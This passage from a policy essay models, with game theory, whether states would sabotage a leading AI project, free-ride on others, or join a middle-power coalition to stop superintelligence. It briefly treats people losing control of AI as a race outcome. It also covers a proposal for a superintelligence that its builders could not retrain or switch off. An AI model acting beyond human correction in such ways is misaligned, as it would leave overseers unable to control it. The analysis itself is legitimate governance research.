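where *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice and *B* measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. If *P* is 80 percent and *B* is 0.75, the laggard will pause only if *C* is at least 1.8. The leader has less to gain from racing because it will probably win anyway, and at these values it will pause even against a racing laggard if *C* is above about 0.3. If *C* is 1, the leader therefore pauses and the laggard races.

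Neither state in this model can sabotage the other, so the trailing state can respond to the leader only by racing or pausing. Roussel and colleagues justify modeling only two states by pointing to the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent, and they leave a version with more states to future work. Based on an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, they expect more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

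A simple extension of another two-country example suggests why. In the final payoff table of *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a country gets 5 if both countries hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Holding back is better if the other country is more than one-third likely to do the same. If there are five other countries and a single racer is enough to spoil the pause, each of the five must be at least 80 percent likely to hold back for holding back to remain the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their numbers beyond their order, so this threshold is only illustrative.

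### How far behind are the others?

The number of countries in such a model depends on how many have a real chance of winning. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, from November 2026, calls the United States and China the world's two leading AI powers and quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said President Trump was confident that the United States was ahead. Trump's confidence is weak evidence, but Delaney also treats the United States as the leader and notes that China has less computing power. He thinks this might keep China from being competitive even if it had the same AI models.

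American policy is partly responsible for that shortage. VOA reports that Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, although it has licensed some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. Chips are not the only factor, though. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones.

The order below these two is harder to establish. In August 2025, AI Frontiers counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models and several more in allied European countries, including Mistral in France. Several companies in one country may count as one contestant if their government would share in the resulting power. A European laboratory's government, however, may be an ally of the leader rather than a rival.

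If only China can realistically overtake the United States, the dispersion effect should be weak. Suppose the United States had a 60 percent chance of coming first, China had 30 percent, and everyone else had 10 percent combined. Under the proportional rule of the lottery contest, China would gain three quarters of any chance the United States lost.

### Who gains if nobody wins?

In the lottery contest somebody must win, but damaging an AI project may leave the world without a dominant power for longer. This changes who gains from sabotage, as an invented example can show. The example extrapolates from the contest models, and neither MAIM's proponents nor its critics have made this calculation.

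Suppose a trailing state values its own dominance at 100, a world that nobody dominates at 60, and domination by another country at 0. An ally of the leader has the same preferences, except that it values the leader's dominance at 70 because it expects protection and a share of the benefits. One act of sabotage lowers the leader's chance of dominance by ten percentage points. The table shows how much each state gains, before subtracting any losses.

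| Where the ten points go | Runner-up | Weaker state | Ally of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody becomes dominant | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| Half to the runner-up, half to nobody | 8 | 3 | −4 |
| All to the runner-up | 10 | 0 | −7 |

If sabotage only buys time, it benefits every state that fears the leader. The weaker state gains as much as the runner-up, and its gain does not shrink as more states share the benefit. The dispersion effect therefore disappears, leaving only the temptation to wait for another state to act. If the runner-up is close enough to take over the lead, the weaker state gains nothing, because it ends up under a different dominant power.

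Suppose sabotage costs the saboteur 5, mostly because of retaliation. In the second and third rows, only the runner-up would act. In the first row, every trailing state not allied with the leader would be willing to act alone but would prefer that another did. If there are four such states, all identical, and one attack is enough, the volunteer's dilemma implies a 78 percent chance that nobody acts. A single trailing state in the same position would certainly act.

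Free-riding could be worse when the runner-up is far behind the leader, because all the trailing states then gain about the same amount from sabotage and none is the obvious one to carry it out. If the runner-up is close behind, the others can leave the sabotage to it, provided they fear it less than they fear the leader.

The table also helps explain Delaney's remark about Russia. A weaker state never gains more from sabotage than the runner-up, but it may have no better use for its money. China can spend more on its own AI projects and perhaps win. If Russia cannot afford a realistic chance of winning, sabotage may be its best option. In the lottery contest, by contrast, the weakest contestant gained the most from effort, because a point of effort cost everyone the same.

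### Survival and the price of retaliation

The 78 percent figure assumes that a state loses nearly as much by carrying out sabotage as it gains from its success. Suppose the leader has a 50 percent chance of dominance, one attack would reduce that chance to zero, and nobody else would take the leader's place. Each trailing state then gains 30 from the attack. If the attacker still loses 5 by carrying it out, the chance that none of four states acts falls to about 9 percent. Real people may hold back even less, since in the laboratory experiments on the volunteer's dilemma, larger groups lacked a volunteer less often.

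States that believe their survival is at stake should therefore free-ride much less. This is probably the best reply MAIM's proponents have to the free-rider objection, and it fits the history of nuclear programs, where Israel acted alone when it felt sufficiently threatened.

But the United States could retaliate far more heavily than Iraq or Syria could. If the harm from retaliation were 40 instead of 5, no trailing state would attack for a gain of 30, even if it were sure that nobody else would. A nuclear war would do far more harm than that. The leader's ability to retaliate would then be enough to protect it, whether or not the trailing states free-ride.

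The cost also depends on the method of attack and the circumstances. Delaney observes that cyberattacks are already a normal part of international rivalry, while missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are not. He adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

Covert preparation may take little extra effort for another reason. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM, argues that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when little is at stake. If so, several states may already have most of the capabilities they would need for sabotage, but each might leave the decision to use them to the others.

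Easy attacks rarely stop the leader for good, however, so the trailing states would repeatedly need one of their number to volunteer. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since the leader may block each method after a rival has used it. One state's failed attack could then make another state's attack less likely to succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that deterrence can only slow AI down, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

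### Several suspects

A leader with several rivals may not know which one to punish for covert sabotage. In the first row of the table, guaranteed retaliation worth 20 would deter a state that gains 6 from sabotage, but a one-in-four chance of it would not.

Uncertainty about who carried out an attack helps some states more than others. If somebody disabled an American AI project, many people would presumably suspect China first, since it has the most to gain and a capable intelligence service. China therefore runs a high risk of retaliation for its own attacks and some risk of retaliation for attacks by others. A weaker state could attack and let China take the blame. China would then have a reason to discourage sabotage by others, or to help the United States find out who was responsible.

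None of this applies to a missile strike, whose origin is usually obvious. A leader that cannot identify the culprit may punish several suspects, as some of the students in Bonn did. Free-riders would then share the punishment without having taken part in the decision to sabotage.

Having more rivals also raises the chance that at least one of them sees a threat where there is none. AI Frontiers warns that the United States or China might mistake the other's ordinary activity, such as buying many advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, for a bid for dominance. If five states watch the leader, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of such a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 23 percent. Not every false alarm would lead to an attack, because the mistaken state would still have to think an attack worthwhile.

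Extra observers should also make it less likely that everyone misses a real bid. This benefit may be smaller than it looks, since the observers may all rely on the same evidence and overlook the same breakthrough. A state that notices the bid may keep quiet to protect its spies, or warn the others so that one of them will act instead.

### Stealing the lead instead

A close follower may not want to damage the leader. Delaney argues that China may expect to stay close behind the United States, perhaps by stealing its models, in which case there would be no American dominance to prevent. Sabotage could even set China back if it destroyed the research that China was copying.

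The weak security that makes sabotage possible also makes theft easier. Under MAIM, other governments must be able to get into a leading project, and a government that can get in may prefer to steal the model. Theft is worth much more to a state with enough chips to run the model at scale. Russia might gain less from it than China would, which is another reason the weaker state could be more inclined to sabotage the project.

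Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing the race is much less frightening if powerful AI does not give one country lasting control over the rest. The winner could not dominate the other nations, at least not all of them together, and they might eventually catch up. Trailing states that expect to resist the leader together later have less reason to sabotage it now. The danger is that they overestimate how well they will cooperate, since later resistance will face the same free-rider problem as sabotage does now.

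*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict. A resilient project loses less from each attack, so all its rivals gain less from sabotage. But security that deters every rival except the strongest can make an attack more likely, and a leader should worry about that. Suppose all four trailing states gain 6 from an attack, the attacker loses 5 by carrying it out, and better security raises that loss to 7 for every state except the runner-up. The three weaker states drop out, and the runner-up is then certain to act because it can no longer leave the attack to them.

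### Allies of the leader

Every value in the table's last column is negative, so an ally of the leader has no reason to join the saboteurs and some reason to warn the leader. The ally may lose only a little if sabotage leaves no dominant power, but it loses a lot if the lead passes to a rival it fears. Counting trailing states therefore overstates how many would benefit from sabotage. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, perhaps for similar reasons.

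An ally that came to distrust the leader might value the leader's dominance at 50 instead of 70. It would then gain 1 from sabotage that led to a world without a dominant power. That is much less than the 5 it would lose by carrying out the sabotage itself, so it would hope for sabotage but leave it to others. Most allies that came to distrust the leader would probably free-ride before they became willing to commit sabotage themselves.

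The states with the most to fear from a leading AI project are not necessarily in a position to sabotage it. A state without nuclear weapons may be easier to dominate, but it is also easier to punish for sabotage. A nuclear-armed state can threaten a leader that tries to dominate it, so it has less need for sabotage.

### The talks between the United States and China

China is the trailing state most likely to have both the means and the incentive to sabotage an American project, so an agreement between China and the United States could affect the other trailing states. The two governments have begun to talk, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a new dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement,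 which are nearly identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. He also said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. VOA reports that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in China later that month, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the meeting included this.

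These terms do not forbid sabotage or limit how quickly either country develops AI. Chan told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. For now, China therefore still has the same reasons and means to act against an American lead.

The incident channel could still affect sabotage by others. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A working channel would let China deny responsibility for sabotage it had not carried out. If the United States believed the denial, it would have fewer states to suspect, and a weaker state could less easily let China take the blame. But China would also deny attacks it had carried out, so a denial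 without evidence might not be convincing.

### What a real settlement would do

Suppose the United States went further and compensated China for leaving its projects alone. In the second row of the table, China would gain 8 from sabotage at a cost of 5, for a net gain of 3, so any offer worth more than 3 would be enough. If the United States has the same preferences as the trailing states, it would lose 7 from the sabotage, so both countries would benefit from an offer worth between 3 and 7. Each weaker state would then lose the 3 it would have gained without acting. Permission to buy more advanced chips could be part of such an offer, though nothing in VOA's account suggests that Washington licensed the H200 sales for this purpose.

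In that case, the settlement makes the leader safe, because China was the only state willing to act. In the first row, however, each of the four states would act if no other state would. If China settles, the other three still face a volunteer's dilemma, and the chance that nobody acts falls only from 78 percent to 76 percent. If only one willing state remains, it will certainly act. A settlement with the runner-up therefore protects the leader only if the weaker states lack the means or the motive to carry out the sabotage themselves.

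The two countries might instead agree to slow down together. Delaney thinks China would probably accept such a deal if it feared superintelligence enough to attack. Weaker states would then benefit from the delay without any sabotage. They might also use it to catch up, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model when it races while the leader pauses.

An agreement between the United States and China to share the lead would be much worse for the other trailing states. They would have to divide their sabotage between two projects, as in the promotion tournament with two strong contestants, and they might face retaliation from both countries. A state that had relied on China to hold back the United States would have waited too long to act.

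The weaker states could try to prevent the settlement by making China a better offer. Three such states would gain a total of 9 from Chinese sabotage in the second row, while the United States would pay at most 7 to avoid it, so they could outbid the United States if each contributed. But each would prefer that the other two paid, and a government can hardly sign an open contract for sabotage. A proposed agreement among middle powers (countries with industrial weight but no realistic chance of leading in AI) is meant to overcome this problem by committing them to act together.

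## A proposed agreement among middle powers to act together

Middle powers cannot expect to build superintelligence first, but many supply things that AI developers need. In December 2025 Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues published *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which proposes an agreement to use this leverage together. The signatories would try to stop every country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, and could begin without a superpower's support. Each main provision addresses a different reason a country might leave the work to others.

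### Betting on a patron

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, predicts that without such an agreement the superpowers will race to superintelligence, and that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The race would then end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates everyone else, people lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader's project and starts a major war.

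A middle power can do little about this alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI projects by withholding parts of the supply chain, but the superpowers would probably build their own replacements within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them would not be very convincing, because it would be hard to define exactly what would trigger their use and a government cannot carry out a nuclear threat in small steps.

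The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", which *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* defines as allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. It must then respect its ally's sovereignty, although nothing could force it to. If each of these four conditions had a 70 percent chance of being met, given the ones before it, the wager would have a 24 percent chance of succeeding.

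The wager resembles the way weak states bandwagon with a potential hegemon, and it also makes joint resistance harder. A country that makes this wager withdraws its leverage from any coalition and usually lets its patron use it.

### A threshold for taking effect

If one country alone imposed trade restrictions on a superpower, it would suffer heavily and achieve little. The agreement therefore takes effect only when its signatories have at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, a government can show it is willing to take part without provoking anyone.

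Rich countries may find the population requirement harder to meet. The European Union produces roughly 18 percent of the world's output but has less than 6 percent of its people. India has about 18 percent of the people and less than 4 percent of the output. Together they would just about satisfy both conditions, but without India the EU would need several other large developing countries.

The threshold removes the risk of paying alone but not the temptation to let others fill it. Suppose, leaving population aside, that twelve countries are considering the agreement and each has 2.5 percent of world GDP, so eight must sign. If each of the others signs with a probability of 60 percent, a given country's signature will be decisive only if exactly seven of the other eleven sign, which happens 24 percent of the time. But the agreement will take effect, and the country will have to bear its costs,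 53 percent of the time. If extra members add nothing, signing is worthwhile only if

0.24 × *b* > 0.53 × *c*,

where *b* is what the country gains from having the agreement and *c* is what membership costs it. The gain has to be about 2.25 times the cost.

In a better equilibrium, exactly eight countries sign. Each of them knows that the agreement would fail without it, so it signs if *b* is greater than *c*. But this is a volunteer's dilemma that needs eight volunteers, and every country would prefer to be one of the four that stay out. Negotiators could resolve this by approaching eight particular countries and persuading each that no other country will sign in its place.

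### Acting in unison

Once the agreement is in force, members still have to act when someone breaks the rules. The agreement sets red lines for AI research in advance, each with its own penalty. The penalties escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. All members are supposed to impose them at the same time.

Fixed penalties give members much less opportunity to wait for each other, because nobody has to go first. The superpower also knows what will happen if it crosses a line. But the penalties only work if members can agree that it has crossed one, and a member that wants to avoid the burden of imposing them can always say that the evidence is unclear.

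The proposal relies on a separate verification system for this, such as the one in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Countries that accept inspection would be relatively easy to judge, but it would be hard to judge a superpower that refuses it, which is the case the coalition exists to address.

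Acting together is also meant to spread retaliation over all the members. Suppose ten members would each gain 8 from stopping a project. Each would lose 2 by imposing the penalties, and the superpower can do 50 worth of damage in return. A country acting alone would lose 52. If all ten act and share the damage equally, each loses 7, for a net gain of 1.

But the superpower chooses whom to retaliate against, and it would probably concentrate the harm on one member rather than spread it across all ten. The other nine would then have to pay that member 5 each to restore the equal division. Each would still gain from the agreement after paying, because its total benefits exceed its total costs, but each would prefer that the other eight paid. A common fund would help if the members contributed before the retaliation began and could not withdraw their contributions.

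### Making it costly to stay out

The agreement tries to deter free-riding through trade restrictions. Members would restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to all non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. In Olson's terms, access to the members' markets is a separate reward for taking part.

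The incentive to join grows with the coalition, but it may be weak at the start. Suppose the trade barriers between members and non-members cost each country an amount proportional to the share of the world economy on the other side. When members make up 20 percent of the world economy, staying out would cost a country only a quarter as much as joining. A country that cared only about trade would not join until members made up more than half of the world economy.

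The United States and China together produce more than 40 percent of world output, so the coalition would need nearly every other economy to exceed half without them. Its position is probably worse than that, because most of the best AI systems are American or Chinese and GDP understates what a country would lose by giving them up. The early members would have to join because they feared superintelligence, not because of the trade rules.

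In the proposal's most hopeful scenario, one superpower eventually joins. Either could severely weaken the other by joining, and the holdout would then face isolation from most of the world. The trailing superpower would presumably be more interested, since it would be giving up a race it expected to lose and would bring the leader down without launching an attack.

### One supplier or many

A single defector can make a trade restriction fail, and the likelihood depends on what the members are withholding. If several countries each make enough of the same component to supply the superpower, the embargo is a weakest-link supply problem, and each additional supplier is another country that could break it.

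According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only provider of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands withheld them, no other country could supply them instead. Advanced chips need many other inputs, and a second country with complete control of one of them could also stop new production by itself.

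Among countries that each hold a different essential input, an embargo is therefore closer to best-shot supply. If the Netherlands acts, the others need not, and they can leave the Dutch to face the retaliation. Defection is then less of a problem than finding a country willing to act. A joint agreement can still help by having the other members compensate the Netherlands, even if they withhold nothing important themselves.

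Both kinds of embargo weaken over time, because the superpower's existing machines and chips will keep working and it can use the delay to develop its own supply chain. The agreement's supporters accept that timing is critical. Diplomatic and economic pressure may be enough early on, but a superpower that thinks superintelligence is close may tolerate almost any temporary loss.

### Self-defence as a last resort

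The agreement's most drastic provision covers that situation. The members would recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and any of them could claim a right of self-defence against it. The agreement permits force in this case but does not require it, so the members again face the volunteer's dilemma.

The provision could still make a volunteer more likely. When Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, governments that benefited from the raid joined in condemning it. Members of the coalition would have promised to treat such an attack as legitimate, so the attacker would face less diplomatic backlash. Their promise would not bind other states, though. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions.

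Military retaliation is the larger obstacle, and recognition by other middle powers does not reduce that risk. Under MAIM, the attacker is usually another superpower with a large nuclear arsenal. A middle power would be attacking a much stronger country, and it could not be sure that its partners would share the consequences.

### Why contributions may not add up

The agreement mainly tries to replace voluntary contributions with fixed obligations. Group contests, in which several players on each side share the benefit of winning, suggest how much this could matter. In Baik and Lee's airport contest, only one resident on each side contributes. When nobody commits sabotage, that contributor is the resident on their side who values winning most.

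The same logic applies to a coalition against a superpower if the contest between them follows the lottery rule. Suppose ten members each value success at 20 and the superpower values it at 80. Let *Z*₁ be the coalition's total effort and *Z*₂ the superpower's. Each side stops when another unit of effort is worth exactly what it costs, so

20*Z*₂/(*Z*₁ + *Z*₂)² = 1 and 80*Z*₁/(*Z*₁ + *Z*₂)² = 1.

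*Z*₁ is therefore a quarter of *Z*₂, and the coalition succeeds 20 percent of the time, however many members it has. A coalition of a hundred such countries would do no better than one country acting alone, because every extra contribution would lead another member to cut its own.

If the ten could commit to act as a single player, they would value success at 200 and win 71 percent of the time. Each would spend about 4.1, up from an average of 0.3 when they decide separately, and each one's expected net gain would rise from about 3.7 to about 10.2. This is a strong argument for binding obligations, and it also means that the coalition has little to gain from signatures without them, however many it collects.

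A very motivated country could improve the coalition's chance of success even without commitments. If one member valued success at 30, it would do all the work and raise that chance to 27 percent. Alfour thinks it was once conceivable that a G20 member would play this role, making a ban on superintelligence its priority and leading the effort, but he now finds this almost inconceivable.

### The alliance puzzle

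Allies may also have to worry about what happens after they win. Suppose three identical players, A, B and C, compete in a lottery contest for a prize worth 900, and A and B consider forming an alliance. The table applies the formulas from *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) to the two kinds of alliance and adds the ordinary three-way contest for comparison.

| | Effort by A and B together | Effort by C | Chance that A or B wins | Expected gain of A and B together | Expected gain of C |
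|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 400 | 200 | 67% | 200 | 100 |
| Alliance that splits the prize equally | 100 | 200 | 33% | 200 | 400 |
| Alliance that fights over the prize afterwards | 36 | 144 | 20% | 54 | 576 |

An alliance does not help A and B here, even if they can agree to share the prize, because each receives only half of it and hopes the other will do the work. If they expect to fight each other afterwards, they are much worse off than if they had never allied. Only C clearly benefits. Economists call this the alliance puzzle because real countries often form alliances anyway.

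Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, show that limited budgets can solve this puzzle. An alliance can become worthwhile when limits of an intermediate size keep players from spending as much as they would like, partly because former allies can then waste less on fighting each other. In the example above, each ally values victory at 225 when spending in the final fight is unlimited, and at 350 when neither can spend more than 100 on it. Middle powers do have limited budgets, but a superpower's much higher limit works against them.

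Ke and colleagues ran the contest in a Munich laboratory with 240 students. In the basic version, two allies competed against a single opponent for a prize of 450, and each player could spend up to 250. Each side's chance of winning was proportional to its spending. In some groups the winning allies split the prize equally, and in others they competed for it in a second contest. In a further group, pairs of strangers played only that second contest.

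Theory predicts that allies who split the prize will together spend 50 while their opponent spends 100. Ke and colleagues found far less free-riding than this, although the players could not talk to one another. But once the opponent was defeated, former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did, and Ke and colleagues report that expecting this fight weakened the allies' joint effort. An earlier draft of the study reported no such weakening, so this finding is less secure.

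The experiment gives the coalition some reason for optimism about free-riding. Members also have less reason to fear a quarrel over the spoils like the one between A and B, because the agreement forbids every country to build superintelligence and nobody would win that prize if it succeeds. One member's safety does not come at another's expense, much as in NATO. That danger would return if a member with strong AI companies saw the superpowers' withdrawal as a chance to get ahead. Inspecting members would therefore be as important as putting pressure on outsiders.

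A model without a common prize may fit middle powers better. In *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026), two players with fixed budgets face the same adversary, but each competes with it for a separate set of prizes, such as markets or territories. In almost every case, some alliance between the two raises their combined payoff. One player can transfer part of its budget to the other or let the other take over some of its contests. Middle powers could similarly divide the work, with some withholding equipment and others paying for the losses. But both partners must share in the higher payoff, or one of them will have no reason to agree.

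### Pressing members one by one

None of these models lets the opponent bargain with individual allies, as a superpower would. A commenter whom Amadori answers on an internet forum objects that the proposal assumes members absorb retaliation together, when the United States can put pressure on each of them separately and make it attractive to leave early. The United States has already bargained with an individual ally in this way, persuading the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

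The superpower may not need to spend much to break up the coalition. Suppose the coalition has twenty members, each values success at 100, and the chance of success is 40 percent. Each departure lowers that chance by two percentage points. A member that leaves therefore loses only 2 in expected value, while the other nineteen together lose 38. The superpower could persuade it to leave by offering 3. It could buy out all twenty members for 60, although the agreement was worth 800 to them.

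The superpower must pay a member more to leave when one departure would ruin the whole effort, as in a weakest-link embargo, because that member gives up its entire expected gain of 40. But the superpower has to pay only one member, so it would spend 41 in total instead of 60. It can spend even less by using threats, because it doesn't have to carry out a threat that works and can use the same threat on the next member.

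Amadori concedes that this is a good point that the first version of the proposal did not address. He suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the example above, a penalty of 10 would raise the payment needed to make each member defect from just over 2 to just over 12. But the remaining members would have to impose the penalty, which would usually hurt them too, and each would again prefer to leave this to the others. A government may also hesitate to join an agreement with such heavy penalties for leaving.

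He ultimately relies on conviction to keep leaders in the agreement. Those with only superficial reasons for joining might be easy to tempt away, but it would be much harder to tempt those who believe that even the best outcome of superintelligence is an all-powerful United States that ends their own country's independence. Most people do not know that companies are trying to build superintelligence, and he thinks awareness campaigns could change public attitudes.

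Conviction reduces the problem but does not remove it. If every member valued success ten times as highly, the superpower would have to offer each of them 20 instead of 2, which might be more than it is willing to give. But even a fully convinced government could reason that the coalition will manage without it. Conviction works better when leaders also distrust the superpower's offers, because a promise of protection is worth very little to a government that expects the superpower to be able to break it within a few years.

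The same commenter points out that if American or Chinese leaders think superintelligence is two to five years away, they will accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. Amadori replies that extreme economic measures could at least slow their projects and give the middle powers time to get serious about military deterrence. The middle powers would then be relying on military deterrence, the least credible part of the agreement, when the superpower has the most to gain from ignoring it.

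### Helping the leader for a price

No government appears to have publicly endorsed the agreement, and others who advise middle powers recommend different approaches. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urges AI safety advocates to focus on national interests instead of global governance. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the superpowers across all of AI and would lose too much by cutting themselves off from them.

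Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has the most detailed plan for working with the leader. He expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks middle powers should bargain with the United States, which needs their help to beat China. In return for that help, they should insist on lasting access to the best AI, on the same commercial terms as American firms and with comparable access for their armed forces. They could also host data centres, invest in the leading companies and support American foreign policy.

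In *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, Davidson offers this as the best plan he could think of and does not claim it will be easy. The United States would take the demand seriously only if its allies could get frontier AI elsewhere, and the only other source is China. Middle powers would therefore have to be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Later, they might also demand that the United States agree in advance to a form of sabotage, by giving them the means to destroy American data centres if it withdrew their access.

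Free-riding is a smaller problem for this part of the plan because access to AI is a private benefit, and a country that does not bargain for it may not get it. The weakness is that countries can end up competing with each other for access. If Japan and the Netherlands bargain separately, Washington can play one against the other, and it can offer guaranteed access as a reward for leaving a rival coalition.

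In Davidson's second stage, if the United States still seems likely to dominate everyone, middle powers should demand that its superintelligence be built to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. This demand is a public good, because such an AI would protect every middle power, including those that had done nothing to obtain it. Davidson observes that the United States would have to be permanently unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or get around it, which outsiders would find very hard to verify. He advises making the demand early, because the middle powers will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead.

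Under this plan, unlike the Vassal's Wager, the allies at least ask for something in return for their loyalty. But until they have a kill switch or an AI that enforces the bargain, they have to trust the leader to keep its word on much of what they ask for.

### Holding one indispensable part

Chatham House sets out four courses for middle powers: specialise, align, share or hedge. A country that specialises tries to dominate one part of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands does through ASML and Taiwan through the chip manufacturer TSMC. Its leverage does not depend on anyone else's cooperation, but it has to keep the asset. Chatham House regards Britain's loss of DeepMind, the AI company Google bought in 2014, as a major strategic failure.

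A country can use such an asset to bargain for itself or for a coalition, but usually not both at once. If the Netherlands promises the United States an uninterrupted supply of chipmaking machines in return for access to AI, it cannot also threaten to withhold them in order to stop superintelligence. The countries the coalition needs most are therefore also the ones that can get the best deals on their own.

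Aligning with one superpower looks much like the Vassal's Wager, but Chatham House judges it more favorably. It cites the United Arab Emirates, which traded its hopes of technological independence for American AI and investment, as a valued partner rather than a vassal. The disagreement is mostly about what AI will be able to do. Aligning with a superpower is reasonable if it will still need its partners in ten years, but very dangerous if superintelligence makes them superfluous.

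Sharing comes closest to the proposed agreement, although its purpose is to build AI and buy it on better terms rather than to stop anyone. Chatham House thinks collective action makes it harder to isolate or coerce any one member. Collective action works best when members face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline, which small groups may manage more easily than large ones. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) likewise recommends partnerships that combine complementary strengths.

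A small group works well for sharing because members can keep the benefits for themselves. A small coalition of middle powers against superintelligence would also have less free-riding, but it might not have enough leverage to succeed. The 20 percent threshold is a compromise between reducing free-riding and having enough leverage.

Some countries hedge, as Japan does, by buying from several suppliers and keeping some abilities of their own. Hedging leaves a government free to join a coalition later, but it also gives that government a reason to delay, and the coalition may not have much time.

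### Starting with the superpowers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would instead start with the leading powers. Its draft treaty centres on a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research until development can proceed safely. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft is written as a bilateral agreement because these two countries lead the world in AI by a substantial margin.

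Free-riding is much less of a problem between two leaders. A pause fails if either keeps racing, so neither can leave the pausing to the other. But they don't trust each other, since each might secretly try to win while the other holds back. The draft acknowledges that verification could expose sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. It argues that a pause is still worthwhile because it expects a race to end in catastrophe.

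MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that deeply hostile powers can still unite against something that threatens them both. Fear of losing control of AI would unite them better than fear of the other country winning, since it gives both governments the same reason to stop. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, similarly argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A government that believed this completely would stop even if its rival did not, since winning the race would be no better than losing it. However, a government may think the danger is real but small enough to risk.

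The treaty does not need every country to sign. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing can detect and deter projects elsewhere. If the United States and China joined, most other countries would lack the means to race and have little hope of resisting the coalition's pressure. Some would free-ride on the pause, which would be harmless unless they tried to use it to catch up.

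The two proposals are compatible, since the middle-power agreement is meant to push the superpowers into a verification system like the one MIRI describes. They differ over who has to act first. If middle powers expect Washington and Beijing to reach an agreement on their own, they have less reason to contribute to a coalition pressing for one. Washington and Beijing may see less need for an agreement while nobody penalizes them for going without one.
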